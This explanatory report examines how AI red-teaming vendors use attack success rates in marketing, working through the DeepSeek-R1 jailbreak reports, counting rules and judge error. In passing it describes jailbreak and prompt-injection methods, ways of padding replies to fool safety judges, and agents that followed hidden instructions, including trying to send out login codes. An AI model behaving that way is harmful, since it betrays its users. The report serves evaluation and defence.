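# Attack success rates as marketing claims by AI red-teaming vendors

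## What an attack success rate measures and how vendors use it

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Some testers try to talk a chatbot into complying with a request it should refuse, which is called a jailbreak. Others hide an instruction in a web page or email so that an AI agent will read it and act against its user, which is called a prompt injection. A growing number of companies sell this testing, and they commonly summarize the results as an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts, or of the harmful goals behind them, that a judge counts as successful. Vendors publish this rate in press releases and on product pages, often next to a percentage from a different test.

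### Who sells and who buys

Gray Swan, based in Pittsburgh, is a fair example of a vendor. Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded it in 2023, and OpenAI became its first client within a month. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, its clients now include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, and AI labs still bring in most of the revenue. Labs also fund its public contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for people who could hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Gray Swan also has close ties to OpenAI, since Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs the committee that oversees the safety of its large model launches.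 The US standards agency NIST describes a joint paper by its own AI centre, the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan and several labs, which uses data from a large public competition.

The other buyers are companies that build AI into their products. ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, runs the testing tool Promptfoo continuously on its own systems. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* (2026) reports that the company tracks an attack success rate for each model update and offers the results to its customers' security chiefs and procurement teams. ASAPP therefore uses an engineering measure as sales material too.

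Larger companies have bought many of the vendors. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counts eight large security vendors that spent more than $2 billion on AI-security start-ups in 18 months, among them Palo Alto Networks ($650 million for Protect AI) and Cisco (an estimated $500 million for Robust Intelligence). The acquisitions have continued since. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a page on a small comparison site, lists Zscaler as the owner of SPLX and Anaconda as the owner of Enkrypt AI, with a CrowdStrike deal for Dreadnode signed but not closed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI, whose own models are widely tested with such tools, agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026. More than 125,000 developers use Promptfoo, according to The Next Web's *The open-source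 AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

Many of these companies also sell guardrails, which are filters that block a model's harmful inputs or outputs. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff describes the test and the filter as parts of a single sale. A worried security chief calls a vendor, the vendor's software attacks the company's models and gets them to produce hate speech or bad advice, and the vendor then offers a filter that supposedly catches nearly all of it. Schulhoff calls this account "somewhat speculative", and he has a financial stake, since he sells red-teaming engagements and courses. But Gray Swan, for one, does sell both Shade, which attacks a customer's system, and Cygnal, which filters its traffic.

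This also makes engineering sense, because attacks that work are good training data for a filter. Forbes reports that Gray Swan trains both products on what its contestants come up with, and Sacra, an investor-research firm, describes how Promptfoo turns scan findings into blocking rules. Free tools are probably another reason. Promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are all open source, so it must be hard to charge much for just a list of successful attacks.

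### High rates and low rates as advertising

Vendors use high attack success rates to sell their tests. Zscaler announced in a headline that 100% of enterprise AI systems were vulnerable, with a median of 16 minutes to the first critical failure. The red-teaming exercises covered 25 corporate environments, according to CIO Dive. Because Zscaler timed each system to its first critical failure, the 100% is a share of systems, and readers can't tell from it how many attacks failed before one succeeded.

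Famous models make the best targets for marketing, because the reader probably uses one. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI for Cisco. The subtitle says the models "collapse" under pressure, but success rates in the multi-turn test, where the attacker adapts over several messages, ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Several vendors had published similar reports on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Lasso Security tested another company's filter, AprielGuard, and reported that 42.2% of its attacks got past it. The filter caught the other 883, so there were about 1,528 attacks in total.

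Vendors use a low attack success rate to sell protection, usually by reporting the share of attacks they catch instead. CrowdStrike advertises 99% detection of prompt attacks for one product, and its announcement about the start-up Pangea promised "up to 99% efficacy". Gray Swan claims the highest block rate on the market without giving a number. A detection rate of 99% means that 1% of the test attacks got past the filter, but fewer than 1% may have succeeded, since the model behind the filter may still refuse. "Up to" marks a maximum, and a buyer would need to know which tests it covers. A filter that blocked every message would catch 100% of attacks, so a detection rate is worth little without the rate of false alarms.

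Suppose a vendor shows a customer an attack success rate of 60% before adding its filter and 1% after. The drop can be credited to the filter only if both tests used the same requests and the same judge, and the attacker in the second test tried to get around the filter. Schulhoff says that vendors usually don't test against such an attacker. Instead, they run a fixed list of prompts that people wrote against other models, which makes the filter look good.

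### From one request to one figure

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. In one contest, Gray Swan collected more than 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and counted 8,648 successes, a rate of about 3.2%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Without the concealment requirement, the same agent behavior would have produced an equal or higher rate.

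Five parts go into any such figure:

- the set of harmful requests
- the attack method, with its number of attempts
- the configuration of the target
- the judge
- the rule that adds single results up to one number

In an invented example, a vendor has a list of 200 harmful requests, and number 57 is for a text message that impersonates a bank to get a customer's passcode. The model refuses the request as written. The vendor's software then rewrites it with a jailbreak technique and sends the new version ten times, because the model's replies vary from run to run. The target is the bare model, without the standing instructions (the system prompt) and the filters that a real bank would add. Seven of the ten replies are refusals, two describe in general terms what such scams look like, and one contains a usable message. Another language model judges the replies, and it counts one success if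 its instructions are strict and three if they are loose.

Request 57's contribution to the success rate depends on whether the evaluator counts attempts or goals. Under the strict judge, it counts as one success in ten trials if the unit is attempts, and as a success if the unit is goals, since one attempt got through. Suppose 80 of the 200 requests behave exactly like request 57 and no attempt succeeds on the other 120.

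| What the vendor counts | Successes | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, strict judge | 80 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Attempts, loose judge | 240 | 2,000 | 12% |
| Requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts, either judge | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| The same, after the vendor drops 100 requests that never succeeded | 80 | 100 | 80% |

All four rows come from one log of 2,000 replies. A company that sells testing has a reason to publish the 80% figure, the model's developer has a reason to publish the 4% figure, and neither would have to make up data. The bank learns little from any of the rows because its assistant has a system prompt and filters, which make it a different target.

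### The rate as an estimate of something else

The most careful treatment of this problem comes from six Microsoft researchers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when anyone may compare two attack success rates at all. (Chouldechova and colleagues first published the paper in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.)

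If two jailbreak methods score 65% and 40% on the same system, the first did better in those particular runs. Calling it the better method is a claim about attacks that nobody has run yet, and so is a vendor's claim that one model is safer than another. Each claim compares two unknown quantities, which statisticians call estimands, and the measured percentages are only estimates of them.

In their framework the tester has to state three things to pin the estimand down. The success criteria, s, define which replies count as undesirable behaviour. The goal distribution, 𝒟, describes which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. The conditions cover the attacker's method, resources and knowledge. If each request gets one plain try, the estimand is the probability

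α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from 𝒟,

where L is the target in a given configuration, P is a request and L(P) is the reply. An attack technique adds a step that rewrites P before the target sees it. The vendor never observes α. It has a finite list of n requests and a judge J that stands in for s, and it computes

rate = (1/n) × [ J(L(P₁); P₁) + … + J(L(Pₙ); Pₙ) ].

If the vendor counts a request as successful when any of K tries succeeds, α becomes the probability of at least one success in K tries, which is a different and generally larger quantity. The rule for combining results therefore partly determines what the vendor is measuring.

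Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. One, which they call conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the two estimands. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. At least as many patients are alive after two years as after three, whatever the drug does, and enrolling more patients would not fix this. They found a similar problem in a published comparison where one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first had 392 replies per request in which to succeed and the second had one.

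The trade press also mixes attack success rates based on different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports 6% for OpenAI's o1, a single-attempt figure for harmful text from OpenAI's own documentation, and shortly afterwards 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a figure reached "with sufficient attempts". Both may be correct, but because they allow different numbers of attempts, they don't show that o1 was thirteen times safer.

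Measurement validity, the other condition, requires each rate to measure its own estimand. It fails if the list of requests is a poor sample of the goals (some published lists contain questions that are harmless to answer) or if the judge makes mistakes, especially if it makes more of them on one model's replies than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues show why giving every model the identical test, which vendors like to stress, is not enough to ensure validity. An intelligence test given in one language does not properly measure the intelligence of children who don't speak it, even if every child gets the same test. A bigger sample doesn't make a rate valid either. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts, which keeps the random error to about two percentage points either way, but the random error would be just as small if the judge misread every fifth reply.

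A definition can also be precise but useless. The paper's example is a tester who counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The tester could measure this almost perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

An earlier workshop version of the argument, *Red Teaming* (2024), held more bluntly that these rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version is more useful to a buyer because it sets out the conditions for a valid comparison. Those conditions are still hard to meet, because testers generally cannot consult s directly and there is no census of what attackers want. The later version also reports that papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code.

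Some vendors' uses of the rate meet these conditions better than others. ASAPP tracks its own systems across updates, which is among the easiest uses to defend, provided that the requests, attacks and judge stay fixed and nobody has trained the new model on the test. Conley and Chang define their rates and state that they measured base models, not deployed products with system prompts and filters. Their ranking is therefore relevant to a company choosing a base model, if the judge is sound. A company choosing between finished products needs the success rates of attacks on those products.

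### Red teaming that needs no rate

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces numbers for comparison. Much red teaming instead seeks what they call an "existence proof", where the tester wants to show that a flaw exists or find a kind of failure nobody had thought of. One working attack is enough for that. If a tester gets a bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance, and someone confirms that the balance is real, the bank has to fix the flaw whether the attack worked on the first try or the four-hundredth. However, a thousand failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail.

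Schulhoff's main complaint about the industry is that such proofs tell the customer nothing new, because automated tools will always find prompts that break any current model. That seems right for general-purpose models, since all 15 in Conley and Chang's test failed at least some of the time. It is much less true of a particular product. Schulhoff himself advises companies to test the places where the model connects to their own data and software, because an engineer can fix a wrong permission found there.

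## One model, several vendors: the DeepSeek-R1 reports of early 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. US technology shares fell, R1 filled the news for a week, and several security companies tested it and published failure rates. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so these rates no longer describe a current product. They are still worth studying because the companies tested what they called the same model, within weeks of each other, and reported rates from 45% to 100%.

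On 31 January, Cisco researchers working with the University of Pennsylvania reported that they had jailbroken R1 on all 50 harmful requests they tried, a success rate of 100%. AppSOC's *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model* gave a failure rate of 91% for jailbreaks. The security company Qualys reported 58% in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025). On the same day as Cisco, Enkrypt AI (2025) announced that R1 was "11x more likely" than o1 to generate harmful content. That claim was based on a rate of 45%, given in its *Red Teaming Report* (2025).

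| Report | Exact target | Requests | Attempts per goal | Judge | Unit counted | Undisclosed | Product recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 100% | R1 at temperature 0 | 50 drawn at random from HarmBench | Unstated | Automatic refusal detection, with human checks | Goals | Which 50 requests, the search algorithm, where R1 ran | Third-party guardrails; mentions its own AI Defense |
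| AppSOC, 91% | "DeepSeek-R1", no further detail | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Nearly everything about the test | AppSOC's platform |
| Bachwani (Qualys), 58% and 61% | An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 | 885 attacks of 18 types; 891 questions in 16 categories | Unstated | Qualys's own judge model for the questions; unstated for the attacks | Attacks; questions | How many different goals lie behind the 885 attacks | Qualys TotalAI, with a free trial |
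| Enkrypt AI, 45% | "DeepSeek-R1", no further detail | Unstated number of "harmful tests" | Unstated; one method adapts to the replies | Unstated | Tests | Number of tests, mix of attack methods | Guardrails, continuous red teaming and monitoring, which it sells |

### What the published details explain

Qualys's rate is lower than Cisco's partly because Qualys did not test R1. DeepSeek had also released smaller models made by distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output. Bachwani tested the one built on Meta's Llama, which has 8 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion. Its refusals could come from Llama's original training or from its training on R1's output, so the 58% is little evidence of how R1 would perform. Bachwani plainly names the variant more than once, but the headline refers only to "DeepSeek", and the subtitle describes an analysis of the company's "flagship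 reasoning model".

The two companies also counted different things. Cisco defined its rate as the percentage of behaviours for which an automated algorithm found at least one jailbreak. Qualys sent 885 attacks and counted each one separately. Many of them were well-known prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character.

Suppose that Qualys combined about 49 harmful requests with each of its 18 attack types, for a total of roughly 885 attacks. If 58% of those attacks worked, then between 58% and 100% of the requests succeeded at least once, and Cisco's way of counting could have given any rate in that range. Nobody outside Qualys can recount the results without knowing how many different requests there were.

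Cisco left a similar gap by not stating how many attempts its algorithm made per request. It says the whole assessment cost less than $50. Even if all of that went on R1, it comes to less than a dollar per request, which could still pay for many replies. Cisco promised details of the algorithm in a later post.

In Qualys's other test, the model failed 61% of 891 questions, a slightly higher rate than under the jailbreaks. This is probably because the questions covered different subjects, including factual errors, legal information, controversial topics and "overreliance" on AI, rather than because the jailbreaks made the model safer. A small model can fail a factual question by getting the answer wrong. The tested model did worst in a category called misalignment and best on sexual content.

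AppSOC grouped even more dissimilar measures together. Besides the 91% for jailbreaks, it published failure rates of 86% for prompt injection, 93% for malware generation, 81% for hallucinations, 68% for toxicity and 72% for "supply chain risks". It attributes the last figure to a lack of clarity about R1's training data and external dependencies. That is a fair concern for a buyer, but it is hard to see what AppSOC could have tested repeatedly to get a 72% failure rate. AppSOC also gave R1 an overall risk score of 8.3 out of 10. The four component scores (9.8, 9.0, 6.7 and 3.4) average 7.2, so AppSOC must weight them, but it doesn't publish the weights.

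AppSOC's 91% and Cisco's 100% may reflect almost the same finding. Cisco used only 50 requests, so a true rate of about 93% could just about have produced its perfect score by luck. AppSOC may also have counted single attempts where Cisco counted goals, in which case AppSOC's result would be more damning. We can't tell whether the results really differ without knowing how many tests AppSOC ran, what it counted as a test and how it judged success.

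### The rates behind "11x"

Enkrypt published more than its headline. It tested R1 in five categories and compared it with o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Category | R1's rate | Against o1 | Against Claude 3 Opus | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 11x | 6x | 2.5x |
| Insecure code | 78% | 4.5x | 2.5x | 1.25x |
| Bias | 83% | similar | 3x | similar |
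| Toxicity | 6.68% | 2.5x | Claude almost at zero | 4.5x |
| Chemical, biological and cyber topics | 13% | 3.5x | 3.5x | 2x |

Dividing 45% by the three ratios in the first row gives about 4% for o1, 7.5% for Claude 3 Opus and 18% for GPT-4o. Enkrypt could have written "2.5x" in its headline just as accurately. In its summary, Enkrypt described R1 as "3x more biased than claude-3-opus", although R1 was about as biased as both OpenAI models.

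The rates in R1's column all come from one company's report, yet they range from under 7% to 83%, a wider spread than the one between the four companies. The difference between Enkrypt AI's 45% and Cisco's 100% could therefore come entirely from which requests each company chose. It could also come from the attacks. Enkrypt AI used two methods for harmful content, one that hides the goal in a story and a more advanced one that rewrites the prompt in response to the model's replies, and the 45% figure doesn't separate their results.

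Enkrypt also doesn't describe its judge, and the sample replies in its report raise some doubt about it. The example of harmful content is an article about how terrorist recruiters win people over, under a title that promises to help counter them. Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), an article written by Enkrypt, states that R1 "drafted a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations", which seems to describe the same reply. The example of insecure code is a short routine that keeps a program in memory under DOS, as some early viruses and plenty of ordinary software did. A strict judge might not have counted either reply as a successful attack, and without a description of the judge, a reader can't tell how much of the 45%, or of the 78%, consists of replies like these.

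Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* provides a fifth rate, which is close to Enkrypt's. It gives an average pass rate of 53.5% over 39 test categories, or an average failure rate of 46.5%. But the two companies probably measured quite different things, since Promptfoo's categories ranged from prompt injection to legal compliance and brand risks.

### Cisco's comparison and the headlines

Cisco's report is the best of the four. HarmBench, which it named as its source, is a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours in seven categories, so anyone can look up what sort of request was in the test. Cisco drew its 50 at random, which rules out picking the ones that R1 was known to fail. It defined its rate, described its judge in outline and stated the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At temperature 0 a model nearly always picks the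 likeliest next word, so a second run should give much the same reply. (Cisco called this "the most conservative setting", and ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* took that to mean that the models would stick to their guardrails as strictly as possible. Temperature doesn't do that.)

Most usefully, Cisco ran the same test on five other models. Its chart of the results reached most readers through the press.

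| Model | Rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | 13 |

Press reports disagree about Claude's attack success rate. ITPro gives 26%, the same as for o1-preview, while SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model except R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%. ITPro's details support a higher figure than 26%. It reports that Claude failed 87.5% of the cybercrime requests and an average of 26.24% in the other categories. If 8 of the 50 requests were about cybercrime, Claude failed 7 of those and about 11 of the other 42, which is 18 in total, or 36%.

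The two-request gap between R1 and Llama could easily be chance, but the 37-request gap between R1 and o1-preview could not. Cisco's data therefore support the claim that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1-preview or Claude, and they support nearly the same claim about Llama and GPT-4o. Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". This is literally true of Llama, but Llama resisted only two requests. One reader commented under the post that, according to Cisco's own graphic, Llama and GPT-4o didn't do much better than R1.

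The headlines singled out DeepSeek. Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) named "Chinese AI startup DeepSeek" in its full headline, and the text compared R1 only with o1-preview, the best performer. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* called R1 the least secure mainstream model to have gone through this kind of test. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reported Llama's 96% but attributed the 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist. CX Today ran the headline *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”*, but the article noted that DeepSeek had not done considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o.

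The coverage also changed the unit from goals to attempts. Gizmodo wrote that R1 "took the bait on all 50 attempts", and SecurityWeek wrote that all of the jailbreak attempts succeeded. Cisco claimed only that its algorithm had found a jailbreak for each of 50 goals, however many attempts that took.

Cisco's explanation was that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". ITPro noted that there was no direct evidence for this, and Cisco's own results give it little support. Llama 3.1 405B, which Cisco did not class as a reasoning model, failed almost as often as R1, while the reasoning model o1-preview failed least. To test the explanation, Cisco would have had to run the same 50 requests on DeepSeek's model before and after the training in question.

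Other companies compared R1 with other models without giving a rate. According to Fortune (2025), the security firm Kela called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT, partly because an old trick that OpenAI had patched still worked on it. Tech Monitor quoted Sam Rubin of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, as saying that his team had jailbroken R1 "at a much faster rate" than other models. The same article reported that R1 did refuse direct requests for harmful content. The vendors agreed that R1 was more vulnerable to attack than the best American models, though their percentages can't be reconciled.

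### What government testers found later

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's models that autumn. It does not sell filters, but it was hardly neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, covers R1, a revised version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. R1-0528, the most secure of the three, still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email to act on a user's behalf. Those built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more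 likely than those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, adds that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

CAISI's result supports the vendors on the direction of the difference but doesn't confirm its size. The ratio of CAISI's 94% to its 8% is nearly 12, close to Enkrypt's "11x", but the similarity is probably a coincidence. Both of CAISI's rates are about twice Enkrypt's 45% and 4%, and CAISI used a later version of R1 and different American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). For the same reasons, readers can't use the 94% to judge whether Cisco, AppSOC or Enkrypt came closest to the correct rate for the original R1.

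CAISI's newer *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is much more explicit about method. It evaluates a model from another Chinese company and includes DeepSeek V4 among the comparison models. To test cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. It sent them to each model first as written and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on that model. Grader models decided whether a reply complied fully, and a separate score measured how many of the relevant details it contained.

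GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyber requests even under the jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its replies less detailed. The second score mattered because a check for refusals alone, like the automatic part of Cisco's judging, would miss this loss of detail. However, the sample of 30 requests was even smaller than Cisco's 50.

CAISI also says it did not test all the models under the same conditions. It reached the American models through cloud services with the developers' safeguards switched on, as the public would use them. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 and ran them on its own servers with no extra filters, as a company hosting them itself might do. According to Ticong, the 2025 evaluation also used local copies, at least of the models whose developers had released them. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results,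 especially for security. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) used DeepSeek's official service and found that V4 Pro blocked every harmful request sent plainly but complied with 98% to 100% of them under attack.

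## How the judge changes the rate

The companies that tested R1 disclosed little about their judges, although the choice of judge can change the rate more than the choice of model does. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate against a small DeepSeek model of 83% with one judge and 27% with another.

### Kinds of judge and their usual mistakes

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If a reply contains none of them, the software counts the attack as a success, even if the reply gives no usable harmful help. For example, a model may answer a request for malware with a short history of computer viruses, or with gibberish. The list can also miss successful attacks, because a reply that opens with "I cannot recommend this" and then gives full instructions counts as a failed attack.

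A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. Meta's Llama Guard is one, and HarmBench, the collection Cisco took its requests from, comes with another. Classifiers process the whole reply, but they can respond to its subject, tone or length instead of its content. They also tend to do worse on replies that differ from their training examples, and jailbroken models often produce strangely written replies.

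Testers can instead give a general language model a rubric, a written description of what counts as success. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-4 to score each reply from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. The success rate depends on the rubric's wording, the cut-off and the judge model's subject knowledge. For example, a model without the relevant chemistry knowledge can't distinguish a working recipe from a made-up one.

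Researchers use human raters to check the other three. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they need a rubric too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people score replies from 1 to 5 for compliance and treated a 3, partial help with significant caveats, as harmful. It also counted instructions that would fail in practice. A team that counted only replies that would actually help a criminal would get a lower rate from the same replies.

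Two of these judges can make the same mistake. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answered some of Andriushchenko and colleagues' attacks with a numbered list in which every step was an unfilled placeholder. The phrase list counted these replies as successes, and GPT-4 gave them 10 out of 10. The researchers added a footnote about false positives to their 100% rate for Claude 2.1, but in the abstract they claim 100% for all Claude models without the footnote.

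In *A StrongREJECT for empty jailbreaks* (2024), Souly and colleagues address empty jailbreaks, which get past the refusal but yield nothing useful. The StrongREJECT judge scores how harmful a reply is, from 0 to 1, instead of only checking for a refusal. Empty jailbreaks seem to be common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Mei and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, who found that a large fraction of supposed jailbreaks were invented or practically useless instructions.

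StrongREJECT's own judge also produces false successes. The Munich and Montreal researchers collected human labels for 6,642 replies that a version of this judge had scored above 0.5. By their counts, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the judge's successes were false. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but its statement that the number of replies falls as the harm score rises fits the counts.) That share is probably higher than in an ordinary test, because one of the attacks tried up to 10,000 variants of each request, so the judge had many chances to make a mistake. However, the labels measure only compliance, so some of the 1,437 harmful replies may have been useless too.

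### From errors to a measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. Let a be the true success rate. Real successes then make up a share a of the replies and add TPR × a to the measured rate, while real failures make up the other 1 − a and add FPR × (1 − a). On average:

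measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different rates. In their example, half the attacks on each of systems A and B actually succeed. The judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but it is stricter with A's replies than with B's.

| Per 100 attacks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
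| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes that the judge marks | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge marks | 8 | 15 |
| Replies judged correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

A vendor could truthfully say that it used the same judge on both systems, that the judge was 80% accurate on each, and that B scored 14 points worse.

The formula can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a. If every attack on a system failed, its measured rate would still equal the FPR, which is 16% for A and 30% for B. Real differences also shrink, because TPR − FPR is only 0.60 for both systems. If A's developers cut its true rate from 50% to 40%, the measured rate would fall by only 6 points.

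Solving for a gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both come to 50%.

The correction works only if someone has measured the TPR and FPR on replies from the same target under the same attack. If a tester measures them on A and also uses them for B, B's corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%.

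The correction is also unreliable when the judge is barely better than guessing. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the tester divides by 0.10, so an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the measured rate contains no information about a. The correction can also give an impossible result. For example, a measured rate of 10% on system A would give a true rate of −10%, which means the sample was unlucky or the error rates were wrong.

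The formula also applies only to single attempts. If a vendor counts a goal as reached when any one of several attempts succeeds, a false success becomes more likely with each attempt. With an FPR of 12% and independent errors, ten attempts per goal would produce at least one false success on 72% of goals, even if every attempt actually failed.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a defence for models that process audio, provides measured values for the formula. It tested a language-model judge on 500 replies, using annotators who couldn't see the judge's verdicts. The annotators found 186 harmful replies. The judge flagged 183 of these (a TPR of 98.4%) but also 43 of the 314 harmless ones (an FPR of 13.7%), often because of their subject matter. The judge therefore rated 45.2% of the replies harmful, compared with 37.2% for the annotators.

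This judge agreed with people on 90.8% of the replies. If it measured a 15% attack success rate on a well-defended model, the corrected rate would be about 1.5%, and nine out of ten reported successes would be false alarms. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to show that a model is weak but nearly useless for comparing two strong models.

*SARSteer* argues that its attack success rates are upper bounds, and that its defence therefore works better than the results suggest. With these error rates, the first claim is right unless about 90% or more of attacks really succeed. The second assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes with the defence on as with it off, which can't be checked from the published table because it pools all 500 replies.

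### Judges checked against people

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four public classifiers on 100 replies, half of which people had labelled harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles, such as stories, and had people label the new versions. The new labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed the harmful content of the replies. The last two columns of the table apply the error formula to their results. A perfect judge would show 50% in both.

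| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Measured rate | Measured rate after rewriting as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 50% | 10% | 30% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 4% | 12% | 54% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 55% | 47% |

A vendor that used ShieldGemma would have reported a rate of 30% for replies that the other three judges scored at about 55%. Style also had a large effect. Changing it to storytelling lowered the rate under three of the judges and raised it under Llama Guard. HarmBench's classifier marked 16 fewer replies out of 100 as harmful after the change. Small differences mean little because the sample is small, and a single harmful reply moves the first column by two points.

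Adding harmless text to the replies misled the judges more. HarmBench's classifier missed 94% of the harmful replies when the researchers added a long enough harmless passage to each. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original replies, missed all of them after a similar addition. The researchers were deliberately trying to fool the judges, and ordinary replies will rarely distort a test's results this much. But a milder effect may occur unintentionally. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in HarmBench's results, the measured attack success rates fell as the target models were allowed to write more, which may well be because judges make more mistakes on long replies.

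*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models and checked four judges against human labels on 2,746 of the replies. Half of those replies were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one passage and 53% in another. HarmBench's classifier was right about only 45% of Llama 3.1's replies to plain requests. A different cut-off wouldn't have helped at least one of the judges, JailJudge, because its scores on Llama's replies were nearly unrelated to the human labels.

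Eiras and colleagues had found HarmBench's classifier 83% accurate and Llama Guard 3 92% accurate. Both judges did much worse in the later study, probably largely because of which replies were included. People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged, which excluded nearly all the plain refusals, the easy cases. The same judges would look far more accurate on a vendor's full log. The "coin flip" result describes their accuracy on doubtful replies, though those may be most of what gets counted as success in a test of a well-defended model.

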